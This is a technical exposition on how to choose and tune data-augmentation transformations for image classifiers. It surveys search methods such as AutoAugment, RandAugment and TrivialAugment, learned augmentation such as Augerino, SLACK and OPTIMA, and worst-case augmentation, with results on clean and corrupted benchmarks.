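Strong cropping led classifiers to mistake pillows for bath towels, a clearer error than confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses". RandAugment and random colour changes had similar effects, often on classes that differ in colour or texture. Classes with fewer training images may be more vulnerable, like the rarer 6s in the earlier example. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer images than the rest, 21% were among the most affected.

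Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the images of the classes that had lost accuracy, but those classes did not recover. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment, average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell further, from 53.9 to 43.0%. Leaving the wheel images uncropped, for example, does not help because the misleading images are close crops of cars.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the cropping for the 50 classes that had gained the most wrong predictions, such as "car" in this example. Accuracy on the worst-affected classes rose to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 76.7%. Mild cropping for every class would have raised accuracy on the affected classes to 59.1%, but lowered overall accuracy by about two points. Overlap between classes therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the harm, since adjusting the cropping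 for just 50 classes recovered nearly half as much accuracy on the affected classes as mild cropping for every class would have.

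## Choosing transformations by testing candidates

Training a classifier on random transformations requires choosing the settings $\phi$ of the transformation distribution. The obvious method is to train a classifier with each of several candidate values of $\phi$ and keep the value that gives the best score on a validation set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training.

Fourteen operations at ten strengths give 140 possible steps and 19,600 ordered pairs, which is too many to test. Testing the operations one at a time isn't enough, because a rotation that is harmless alone may ruin an image that a shear has already slanted. Each trial normally takes a full training run, and its score depends partly on chance. In *TrivialAugment*, Müller and Hutter (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network ten times with identical settings, and their confidence interval implies a standard deviation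 in accuracy of about 0.14 percentage points. With that much noise, the top scorer among 90 equally good settings would score about a third of a percentage point above the average.

The hardest problem in testing candidate transformations is that developers rarely have validation images from the conditions their classifier will meet. They can choose the transformation that gives the best accuracy on clean images or on stand-in corruptions, but it may not work well in real fog.

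### Choosing by eye

The easiest test is to look at the transformed pictures, as Modas and colleagues did for most of PRIME's transformation strengths. This guards against transformations that make the label wrong, but it doesn't show what a network will learn, which may be why PRIME's settings were too strong for CIFAR-10.

The right choice can also depend on factors that can't be seen in the images, such as how many there are to train on. *AutoAugment* reports results for Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, on photographs of house numbers. Cutout lowered a network's error from 1.5% to 1.3% with about 600,000 training images, but raised it from 13.2% to 32.5% with only 1,000.

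### AutoAugment

AutoAugment replaces the human judge with an automatic search over transformation distributions, called policies. Each policy has five sub-policies, and each training image receives one of them at random. A sub-policy applies two operations in a fixed order, each with its own probability and strength. For example, one sub-policy for house numbers shears the image with probability 0.9, at strength 7 out of 10, and then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. Of the images given this sub-policy, 72% on average undergo both operations and 2% undergo neither.

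With 16 operations, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities, there are 1,760 options for each operation. A policy contains ten operations, so the number of possible policies is

$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}.$$

The search repeats four steps:

1. A small neural network, the controller, makes 30 choices in sequence: an operation, a probability and a strength for each of the ten places.
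2. A small classifier trains from scratch with the resulting policy. For CIFAR-10, it makes 120 passes through 4,000 images.
3. The classifier's accuracy on validation images becomes the reward, $R$.
4. The controller's parameters $\omega$ change so that successful policies become more likely.

The fourth step needs reinforcement learning, because there is no usable formula for how $R$ depends on the controller's choices. In its simplest form, the update is

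$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\omega \log P_\omega(\text{policy}),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards, and $P_\omega$ is the probability that the controller picks this policy. If the average reward is 80% and a policy earns 82%, its 30 choices become more likely, and if it earns 79%, they become less likely. AutoAugment uses a variant of this rule, proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far the controller can move at once.

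The controller tried about 15,000 policies for each dataset. The researchers then combined the best five into one policy with 25 sub-policies and used it to train full-size networks. The search took 5,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time for CIFAR-10, or about seven months on one GPU, and 15,000 hours for ImageNet. A Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.1% with Cutout alone to 2.6%, and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.3% to 77.6%.

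The search found policies that suited each dataset. On CIFAR-10 it favoured colour changes and almost never inverted an image, but for house numbers it often chose shears and inversions, which leave a digit readable. When the researchers randomised the probabilities and strengths in the CIFAR-10 policy, the error rose to 3.0%. Randomising the operations as well gave 3.1%, no better than Cutout alone, so in this test the search accounted for essentially all of the gain over Cutout.

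Later search methods needed far less computation. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) trains 16 networks in parallel in a single run and adjusts their settings as they train. *DADA* (2020) reports that the search for CIFAR-10 took 5,000 GPU hours with AutoAugment, 5 with Population Based Augmentation, and 0.1 with its own gradient-based method, with final errors of 2.6, 2.6 and 2.7% respectively.

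### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation saves trials by choosing each one carefully. It fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far, on the assumption that similar settings have similar scores. For every untested setting $\phi$, the model gives a predicted score $\mu(\phi)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\phi)$, which grows with distance from the settings already tested. A common rule is to try next the setting with the largest value of

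$$\mu(\phi) + \kappa\,\sigma(\phi),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ favours unexplored settings.

In an invented example, a developer is choosing the largest allowed rotation and has tested 5° and 30°. The model predicts an accuracy of 70.2 ± 0.2% at 7°, 70.0 ± 1.0% at 17° and 66.0 ± 1.5% at 60°. With $\kappa = 1$, adding the uncertainty to each prediction gives 70.4, 71.0 and 67.5, so the next trial is at 17°. The predicted accuracy there is slightly lower than at 7°, but it is less certain, so the true accuracy could be higher. The new score changes the predictions for nearby angles and reduces their uncertainty, and the process repeats until the budget runs out. The model can also allow for noise in the scores, so that one lucky run doesn't determine the choice.

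The method works best with a handful of settings, since 25 trials leave most of the search space unexplored when there are dozens. It can also tune transformations used at prediction time, where trials take less compute because they need no training.

Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, used Bayesian optimisation to tune a single setting of Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs. They ran 25 trials of 15 passes each through CIFAR-10, then trained a network for 50 passes with the best value. It reached 93.4% accuracy on clean images and 72.4% on corrupted ones. Their own method, which adjusts the setting during training, reached 95.0% and 78.5% in about a quarter of the time. The short trials may have skewed the search towards settings that make the network learn quickly. In a test on text, the two approaches were almost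 equally accurate, so the gap on CIFAR-10 is not a general weakness of Bayesian optimisation.

Fast AutoAugment combines Bayesian optimisation with a score that takes much less computation, because no candidate needs its own training run. As Müller and Hutter describe it, the method trains networks on unaltered images, then looks for transformations under which those networks still label held-out images correctly. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) describes the aim as matching the distributions of transformed and original images instead of directly minimising the error.

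### RandAugment

AutoAugment and many of its successors save time by searching with a small network or a fraction of the data. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) tested whether transformations chosen this way suit the full task. They trained Wide ResNets of seven widths on CIFAR-10 at a range of transformation strengths. The best strength rose steadily with the width of the network, and it also rose with the number of training images. The second result is surprising because small datasets usually benefit most from measures against memorising. They suggest that strong transformations may drown out the useful signal when there are few images. A small-scale search therefore tends to choose strengths that are too low for the full task.

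Searching with a small network may lose little accuracy in practice. *SLACK* (Marrie, Arbel and colleagues, 2023) presents a new search method, which also chose stronger transformations for larger networks. But a large network reached 83.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the search used a small network and 84.1% when it used the large network itself, a difference within the margin of error.

RandAugment makes the search small enough to run on the full task. For each image, it draws $N$ operations from a list of 14, all equally likely, and applies them at a common strength $M$. Only $N$ and $M$ need to be chosen, which gives about $10^2$ possible settings. For CIFAR-100, Cubuk and colleagues tried eight settings, with $N = 1$ or 2 and $M = 2$, 6, 10 or 14, and scored them on 5,000 held-out images. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 77.6% accuracy with RandAugment, the same as with AutoAugment, and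 the much larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.0%, compared with 84.4% with AutoAugment.

Tuning one number instead of two may be enough. *Optimizing Data Augmentation Policy Through Random Unidimensional Search* (2021) reports results for every combination of ten values of $N$ and ten values of $M$ on two tasks. Raising either number had much the same effect, so the paper merges them into a single setting for the overall amount of transformation.

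### TrivialAugment

TrivialAugment needs no search. For each image, it picks one of the 14 operations and one of 31 strengths uniformly at random. Müller and Hutter compared it with RandAugment, whose settings they chose by testing every combination of 30 strengths and three values of $N$. The search took 90 training runs, plus one for the final network, which reached 96.42 ± 0.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10. TrivialAugment needs only one training run and reached 96.62 ± 0.09%.

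The table combines search-space sizes from Cubuk and colleagues, search times from Marrie and colleagues, and accuracies collected by Müller and Hutter for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Without any of these methods, the Wide ResNet reached 82.2% and ResNet-50 reached 77.2%.

| Method | Possible settings | Search on CIFAR-10 (GPU hours) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
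| AutoAugment | $10^{32}$ | 5,000 | 82.9 | 77.6 |
| Population Based Augmentation | $10^{61}$ | 5 | 83.3 | – |
| Fast AutoAugment | $10^{32}$ | 3.5 | 82.7 | 77.6 |
| RandAugment | $10^{2}$ | 25 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 0 | 84.3 | 78.1 |

Part of TrivialAugment's lead comes from the ranges of transformation strength that people chose beforehand. The CIFAR-100 result uses wide ranges, with rotations of up to 135°. With RandAugment's narrower ranges, accuracy was 83.5%, barely ahead of the other low-compute methods in the same training set-up. The wide ranges also lowered a smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.6% to 96.3%. The list of operations matters too. Adding blur, smoothing and flips to a longer list lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, though removing four of the 14 standard operations made little difference.

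Marrie and colleagues point out that the supposedly automatic methods also rely on hand-picked transformations, such as random crops and Cutout, which researchers knew to suit these datasets. They removed these extras and widened the ranges. Sampling uniformly from all the remaining options then gave 82.8% on CIFAR-100, and their search raised this to 84.1%. A search therefore seems most useful when nobody has found good defaults, as may be true of medical or satellite images.

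Marrie and colleagues also ran the search from *Deep AutoAugment* four times. The resulting networks averaged 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with the 84.0% that the paper had reported. A single search, like a single training run, can produce an unusually good result by chance.

For ordinary photographs, TrivialAugment is the sensible starting point, and Siedel and colleagues note that PyTorch's best published classifiers use it.

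### Affinity and diversity

Developers could avoid many trials if they could predict which transformations will help. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, propose two measures for this. *Data Augmentation on Graphs* (2022) defines them as ratios:

$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on transformed validation images}}{\text{accuracy on clean validation images}}, \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{\text{final training loss with the transformation}}{\text{final training loss without it}} .$$

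Affinity is low if the transformed images are unfamiliar to a network trained on clean images. It is the network's accuracy on transformed validation images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, so it is 0.9 if the network labels 81% of the transformed images and 90% of the clean ones correctly. Diversity is high if the transformed images are hard to learn. It is the final training loss with the transformation divided by the loss without it, so it is 3 if the transformation raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.3.

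Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that the two measures predict how well a transformation works only when used together. For example, a change too small to notice has almost perfect affinity but gives the model nothing new to learn. Replacing every picture with static makes the training data very hard to learn but teaches the model nothing about the classes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) cites several studies in which transformations that scored high on both measures worked best. Such transformations are hard to find because, as *DivAug* (2021) reports, those that score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other.

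A developer can measure the affinity of every candidate with one network trained on clean images, but measuring diversity, as defined here, requires a separate training run for each candidate. Measuring diversity therefore saves time only if a short run gives a good enough estimate.

Neither measure was designed to predict robustness. The standard ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of clean images correctly but only 29.3% of images with Gaussian noise, so noise like that in ImageNet-C has an affinity of about 0.39. Yet training with noise improved accuracy on many other corruptions, so low affinity is a poor reason to reject a transformation if people can still recognise the pictures.

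### Tuning for clean accuracy

AutoAugment, RandAugment and most related methods choose transformations by clean accuracy alone, but AutoAugment also improved robustness. When Yin and colleagues tested its policy on CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy rose from 77 to 86%, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. Accuracy improved on every corruption except pixelation, where it fell from 73 to 71%. It rose from 54 to 86% under impulse noise and from 90 to 95% in fog. On 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, average accuracy rose from 51 to 59%, with a fall only on zoom blur.

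Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the benchmark. But the CIFAR-10 policy also uses equalising and automatic contrast heavily. If those stayed in, they may explain part of the rise from 82% to 95% on low-contrast images.

This success doesn't show that clean accuracy is a good score for choosing robust transformations. In tests by Siedel and colleagues, TrivialAugment, with no tuning, also raised corrupted accuracy on TinyImageNet by almost 15 points, so the variety of operations may matter more than the search. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports only a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness. For example, StyleAug slightly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered robustness, and PixMix did the reverse on ImageNet.

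Efe and Temizel (2026) found a much larger mismatch in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, which tested systems that inspect factory products for missing or wrongly combined parts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a sound one, where 50% is guessing. The best system on clean images scored 97.7%, but only 68.1% when most of the test images were darker or zoomed out. Efe and Temizel's own classifier scored 93.2% on clean images and 92.5% on the altered set, so choosing by clean score would have selected the system that did much worse on altered images.

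### Weighing clean against corrupted accuracy

If a developer can measure both accuracies, the choice depends on how often corrupted images will occur. Let $a$ be a classifier's clean accuracy, $r$ its corrupted accuracy and $p$ the share of corrupted images in use. Its expected accuracy is

$$A(p) = (1-p)\,a + p\,r = a - p\,(a-r).$$

Modas and colleagues compared six ways of training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. The last three columns apply the formula to their results.

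| Training | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | $p=5\%$ | $p=30\%$ | $p=60\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.0 | 49.7 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 65.0 |
| AugMix | 88.7 | 60.7 | **87.3** | 80.3 | 71.9 |
| DeepAugment | 86.3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 75.1 |
| PRIME | 85.9 | 71.6 | 85.2 | 81.6 | 77.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 86.5 | 73.1 | 85.8 | **82.5** | 78.5 |
| DeepAugment with PRIME | 84.9 | 74.9 | 84.4 | 81.9 | **78.9** |

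Standard training, DeepAugment alone and PRIME alone are never the best choice, because for each of them another method is better on both clean and corrupted images. For the remaining three,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AugMix:}\quad & A(p) = 88.7 - 28.0\,p\\
\text{DeepAugment with AugMix:}\quad & A(p) = 86.5 - 13.4\,p\\
\text{DeepAugment with PRIME:}\quad & A(p) = 84.9 - 10.0\,p .
\end{aligned}$$

Setting the first two equal gives $2.2 = 14.6\,p$, so $p \approx 0.15$. Setting the last two equal gives $1.6 = 3.4\,p$, so $p \approx 0.47$. AugMix is therefore best if fewer than about 15% of images are corrupted, DeepAugment with AugMix is best between 15% and 47%, and DeepAugment with PRIME is best above that.

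The first threshold is fairly stable. If each gap between the two methods were wrong by half a point, it could fall anywhere from 12% to 18%. The second depends on two small gaps, so the same errors could put it anywhere from 32% to 62%. Near the second threshold, the two methods are so close that it may be better to choose by how much computation training needs. PRIME takes 1.27 times as long as standard training and AugMix 1.20 times, while DeepAugment also needs two large image-to-image networks.

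The calculation assumes that real corruptions match the benchmark, with 15 types and five severities all equally common. A roadside camera, however, is exposed to light rain far more often than to frosted glass. Mild conditions leave less accuracy to recover, which raises the thresholds. Unfamiliar corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C-bar, also raise them. The advantage of DeepAugment with AugMix over AugMix alone was half as large on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C. If the 12.4-point advantage used in this calculation were halved to 6.2, the first threshold would rise from 15% to 26%.

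It also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake on a corrupted image is $w$ times as serious as one on a clean image, the first threshold becomes $2.2/(2.2 + 12.4\,w)$, which is under 6% for $w=3$. A developer who knows the local conditions can replace $r$ with an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs, but a yearly average may still be misleading because fog tends to last for days at a time.

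### Tuning on stand-in corruptions

ImageNet-C sets aside four extra corruptions for tuning, but two of them, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble corruptions in the test. Choosing a noise strength by its results on speckle noise is almost the same as choosing it by its results on shot noise, which is in the test. Information about the test then reaches the developer through the validation set. This is called validation leakage, and it makes the test score overstate how well the classifier handles unforeseen distortions.

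Another experiment by Yin and colleagues indicates how much such resemblance can matter. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of the available corruptions, then tested each network on the one left out. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Missing corruption | Standard training | Training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 |
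| Low contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |

Shot noise and Gaussian blur closely resembled some of the training corruptions, such as speckle noise and defocus blur, and the networks classified images with them almost as well as clean images. Fog did not closely resemble any training corruption, and accuracy on it hardly improved. Training on corruptions leaks far more information about the test than tuning a few settings on them, but both bias the measured robustness upward. Tuning on one group of corruptions, such as blur, and testing on another, such as weather, would reduce this bias.

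Leakage can also come from the training transformations themselves. *ActiveAugment* (2026), for instance, attributes much of its method's overall gain to robustness against the types of transformation used in training. The remedy is to train a second classifier without the overlapping operations, as Efe and Temizel did. Their full recipe included brightness changes and zooming out over the same ranges as the test. The second version left out zooming and all the brightness, contrast and sharpening operations.

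| Training | Clean AUROC (%) | AUROC on the altered test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Without overlapping operations | 93.2 | 92.5 |

The overlapping operations raised both scores by about the same amount, and the drop between the two test sets was under one point with or without them. Familiarity with the test conditions therefore explains little of this classifier's robustness. Efe and Temizel could not have known this from the full recipe alone. They base their claims about robustness on the second version, which still trained on blur, noise and compression. That training may have helped it cope with darker and smaller images.

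## Adjusting transformations while the classifier trains

Most of the methods described so far fix the transformation distribution before the final training run, often after testing candidates in repeated runs. A developer can instead update the distribution's settings $\phi$ alongside the network's parameters $\theta$ during a single run. This saves computation and lets the transformations change as the network improves.

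Researchers have adjusted transformations during training in two opposite ways. Some adjust $\phi$ to lower a loss, looking for a distribution that the classifier can learn from. Others use worst-case selection, which adjusts the transformations to raise the loss and so finds ones that make images hard to classify. On its own, the first approach makes the transformations too weak and the second makes them too strong, so both need an additional component that somebody has to choose.

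### Why the training loss alone switches transformations off

The simplest idea is to lower the training loss by gradient descent over $\phi$ as well as $\theta$. It fails because unaltered images are easier to fit. For small random noise, the loss rises roughly with the square of the noise's strength. Suppose that the loss under some transformation of strength $s$ behaves in the same way:

$$\text{loss}(s) = a + b\,s^2, \qquad b > 0 .$$

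Here $a$ is the loss on unaltered images, and $b$ measures how sensitive the network is to the transformation. The minimum is at $s=0$, so gradient descent switches the transformation off. Chatzipantazis, Pertigkiozolou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization*, confirm that the learned distribution typically ends up putting all its weight on leaving the image unchanged.

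One remedy is to add a reward for strength, such as $-k\log s$, which makes $s=0$ infinitely costly. The slope of the new loss is zero when $2bs - k/s = 0$, which gives

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{k}{2b}} .$$

With $b=0.5$ and $k=0.02$, the strength settles at about 0.14. With $k=0.08$ it would settle at 0.28. The developer now has to choose $k$ instead of $s$, and the training loss can't be used to guide that choice.

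The exchange can still be worthwhile. One value of $k$ can serve many operations because each has its own $b$ and therefore its own strength. If $b$ is a hundred times larger for a shear than for a colour change, the shear's strength is a tenth as large. The strength also grows during training as the network learns to ignore the transformation and $b$ falls.

Chatzipantazis and colleagues derive a reward of this kind from a theoretical limit on the error on new data. If the method always applies an operation, draws its strength between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and has a largest permitted range $A$, the penalty is $\log(A/\alpha)$, which is $-\log\alpha$ plus a constant. The theory also gives a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training images. For 50,000 images, the weight is 0.0045, which would give a strength of 0.07 in the example above. But they acknowledge that such limits are usually too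 loose to guarantee anything for deep networks, so there is little reason to think this weight is the best one.

### Augerino

*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) presents Augerino, which learns the ranges of rotations, shifts, scalings and shears from the training images alone. To rotate an image, Augerino draws a number $\varepsilon$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and turns the image by $\varepsilon\phi$, where $\phi$ is the range being learned. Because the draw of $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $\phi$, Augerino can compute how the loss changes with $\phi$ and update it by ordinary gradient descent. At prediction time, it averages the network's outputs over several transformed copies of the image.

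Its training loss contains a reward for wide ranges:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[L(f_\theta(T_{\varepsilon\phi}(x)),\,y)\big] - \lambda\,\|\phi\|^2 .$$

This reward would work badly in the simple model above. The total would be $a + (b-\lambda)s^2$, so the strength would fall to zero if $\lambda$ were below $b$ and grow without limit if $\lambda$ were above $b$. Yet Benton and colleagues report that the choice of $\lambda$ hardly matters. They attribute this to the loss having a different shape in their experiments, where it is almost flat as long as the transformation leaves the label correct and then rises steeply.

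One experiment uses pictures of two video game characters, Mario and Iggy, each turned by up to 45° from upright or from upside down. The label records the character and whether it is closer to upright or upside down. A further turn of up to 45° never changes the correct label, but a larger one can. Augerino learned a range close to 45° at all three values of $\lambda$, which differed by a factor of ten.

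Suppose the loss is flat up to 45° and then rises as $c\,(s-45)^2$. The best range is then $45c/(c-\lambda)$. For $c=10$, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the best range only from 45.05° to 45.45°.

On randomly rotated handwritten digits, Augerino also learned to use nearly all rotations and reached 98.9% accuracy. When the label was the angle of a photographed face, it correctly kept the network sensitive to rotation.

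These tasks have a sharp boundary between harmless and harmful changes. Blur and haze probably don't, since details disappear gradually and the loss rises from the start. The size and form of the reward would then matter again, as they already do for rotation in some designs. *AugNet*, a related method from *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022), tended to cancel every transformation when it had no reward, and it missed the correct angle when trained with Augerino's reward instead of its own.

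Augerino also uses one distribution of transformations for all classes, a limitation that *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out. A half-turn is harmless for a handwritten 0 but makes a 6 look like a 9, so the classes that tolerate the least transformation can restrict the range for the others.

The larger problem for robustness is that Augerino searches for transformations that don't affect the labels in the training set, and clear-weather photographs contain no information about whether the classifier will later have to work in fog.

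### DADA and SLACK

Validation images offer another way to avoid the collapse. The network's parameters minimise the loss on transformed training images, while $\phi$ minimises the loss on separate, unaltered images:

$$\min_\phi\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\, L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\phi).$$

This is a bilevel problem, because one minimisation is nested inside another. Switching off all transformations no longer automatically gives the lowest loss, because the validation loss rises if the network then memorises its training images.

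Solving the inner problem exactly would take a full training run for every change in $\phi$. Marrie and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which replaces $\theta^*(\phi)$ with the result of a single training step. With this shortcut, their method, SLACK, computes two gradients with respect to the network's parameters for each sampled transformation, one for the loss on images altered by that transformation and one for the validation loss, and takes their dot product. If the dot product is positive, a training step on the altered images also lowers the validation loss, so SLACK makes the transformation more likely.

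In an invented example with two parameters, the validation gradient is (1, 2). The gradient is (2, 1) for rotated images and (−1, 0) for inverted ones. Their dot products with the validation gradient are 4 and −1, so rotations become more common and inversions rarer.

DADA uses the same one-step shortcut. It learns a probability for each pair of operations and one fixed strength for each operation in a pair, then keeps the best pairs. Choosing a pair is a discrete decision and has no gradient, so DADA uses an approximate gradient, which Marrie and colleagues describe as inherently biased.

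They also retested the transformations that DADA had selected. A Wide ResNet trained with them reached 82.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. DADA's starting point, with all pairs equally likely, reached 82.8% when each strength was drawn at random, so the search gained nothing over random choice in this test.

SLACK's gradient estimate is unbiased for the one-step problem but varies greatly from one batch to the next. Marrie and colleagues found that the basic procedure is unstable, partly because a single training step is a poor substitute for full training. Some updates to $\phi$ therefore go in the wrong direction, and the random variation adds to the error. When an update mistakenly makes a transformation more likely, the program samples it more often, which reinforces the mistake. On CIFAR-100, the distribution could collapse onto a few operations.

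SLACK contains the problem with three measures:

- It first trains a network with all operations equally likely.
- It then works in ten rounds (on CIFAR), each of which restarts from that network and retrains it with the current distribution before changing $\phi$ again.
- Within a round, a penalty keeps the probabilities of the operations close to their values at the start of the round.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the penalty, the Wide ResNet's accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 84.1% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 difference is within the margin of error.

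In a second experiment on CIFAR-100, SLACK beat uniform sampling by 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.3. Learning only the probabilities or only the strength ranges gave a much smaller gain. On ImageNet-100, SLACK reached 86.1% and uniform sampling 85.8%, again within the margin of error, while TrivialAugment's wide ranges gave 86.4% with no search. SLACK did learn some sensible rules, such as discarding colour inversion for photographs but keeping it for quick line drawings, which remain readable when inverted.

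All these results are for clean accuracy. A developer could corrupt the validation images instead, at the risk of validation leakage.

### OPTIMA

Matymov and colleagues' own method, OPTIMA, which outperformed Bayesian optimisation in their CIFAR-10 test, uses neither validation images nor an explicit reward. It starts from a different definition of what the classifier predicts. The probability of a label is the average over the transformation distribution:

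$$p(y \mid x,\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g\mid\phi)}\big[\,p(y \mid T_g(x),\theta)\,\big].$$

Ordinary data augmentation treats $K$ altered copies of a photograph as $K$ independent pieces of evidence. According to an analysis by Matymov and colleagues, which rests on a simplified model of the network, this makes the classifier understate its uncertainty by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$. What they call the augmented likelihood counts each photograph only once.

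The aim is to find settings under which the observed labels are probable, averaged over all plausible networks. This average is impossible to compute, so OPTIMA maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid T_g(x_i),\theta)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big).$$

The distributions $q(\theta)$ and $q(\phi)$ are OPTIMA's current estimates, and $p(\theta)$ and $p(\phi)$ are priors chosen before training. The first term is the ordinary training loss on transformed images with its sign reversed. By itself it would drive the strength to zero, as before. The last term opposes this by pulling $\phi$ towards its prior.

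The bound replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is never larger. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another, the logarithm of the average is −0.357 and the average of the logarithms is −0.399. The difference is at most

$$\frac{L^2\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the transformations and $L$ limits how fast the log-probability changes with them. This creates a trade-off. A larger variance covers more transformations but makes the bound less accurate, especially for a sensitive network. With $L=2$, the error is at most 0.02 for $\sigma=0.1$ but can reach 0.5 for $\sigma=0.5$.

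The prior appears to have much the same role as $k$ did. In a curve-fitting experiment, OPTIMA widened the noise from 0.10 to about 0.18, which Matymov and colleagues interpret as the best width for the data. But their prior had a width of 0.2, so the result may partly reflect the prior. The prior's influence is clearer in a test on text, where the transformation hid random words. OPTIMA settled on hiding 6% of the words when the prior was centred on 10%, and 30% when it was centred on 30%. Accuracy was 52.4% in both cases, but the developer's choice of prior had a large effect on the calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy), which was 0.142 with the first prior and 0.046 with the second.

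The next table gives OPTIMA's results with ResNet-50 as the percentage of ImageNet and ImageNet-C images classified correctly. "Fixed" means the same kind of transformation with constant settings. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. In the last three rows, a pretrained network was trained for ten more passes over the data, and only its last layer represented uncertainty about the parameters.

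| Transformation | Clean, fixed | Clean, OPTIMA | Corrupted, fixed | Corrupted, OPTIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, ordinary network | 76.1 | 76.8 | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| Mixup | 75.39 | 74.97 | 38.31 | 38.35 |
| CutMix | 74.17 | 74.34 | 36.72 | 36.40 |
| AugMix | 74.71 | 75.33 | 38.55 | 39.32 |

The largest gain on corrupted images is 1.5 points, and with CutMix accuracy fell slightly. The paper gives no margins of error here, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. None of the last three networks clearly beats a standard ResNet-50, which classifies about 39% of the corrupted images correctly. The public AugMix network reaches 48.3%, so ten passes were probably too few for AugMix to have its usual effect. Calibration improved more consistently; with Mixup, for example, the calibration error on corrupted images fell from 0.062 to 0.045.

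### Training on the hardest transformations

Worst-case selection turns the first approach around. The network still minimises its loss, but on the transformation that raises that loss most:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{g \in G}\, L\big(f_\theta(T_g(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The set $G$ contains the permitted transformations. If the loss is $a+bs^2$, maximising it always moves the strength $s$ to the upper limit instead of to zero. Without a limit, the search would blank out the picture, and the label would no longer describe it. Each method below therefore has a rule that keeps the content recognisable.

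A program cannot check every transformation in $G$, but it can draw $k$ at random and keep the one with the highest loss, or start from one and repeatedly change its parameters in the direction that raises the loss. Ordinary random augmentation is the first method with $k=1$.

Training on the worst of $k$ random transformations, the one with the highest loss, largely amounts to using stronger transformations. Suppose there is a single operation, a stronger version always raises the loss more, and strengths are uniform between zero and the limit. The strongest of $k$ draws then averages $k/(k+1)$ of the limit, or 50% for one draw and 91% for ten. A developer could get nearly the same effect with far less computation by raising the strength of ordinary random draws. Worst-case selection offers more when the hardest transformation depends on the image or on how several operations combine.

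### AdversarialAugment

DeepAugment alters its image-to-image networks at random. AdversarialAugment, introduced in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021), instead searches for the alterations that most increase the classifier's loss. It adds a change $\delta$ to the parameters $\psi$ of such a network and adjusts $\delta$ by several gradient steps for each image.

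Two limits protect the label. The first restricts the change in each layer $i$ relative to the size of that layer's parameters:

$$\max_i \frac{\|\delta_i\|}{\|\psi_i\|} \le \nu .$$

On CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues found that $\nu = 0.015$, a change of 1.5%, gave varied images without destroying their content. As a second limit, the program measures the structural similarity between the original and the distorted image, and reduces $\delta$ if the similarity is too low.

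The theory behind the method requires the permitted distortions to include those in the images the classifier will later be given. Calian and colleagues tested this by searching for changes to two of the networks, EDSR and CAE, that would reproduce each CIFAR-10-C corruption. Both networks reproduced most of the corruptions well but failed on brightness and snow.

Their ImageNet results use images only 128 pixels wide, so they are not comparable with those in earlier tables. Some versions used only EDSR for the distortions, and others used four different networks.

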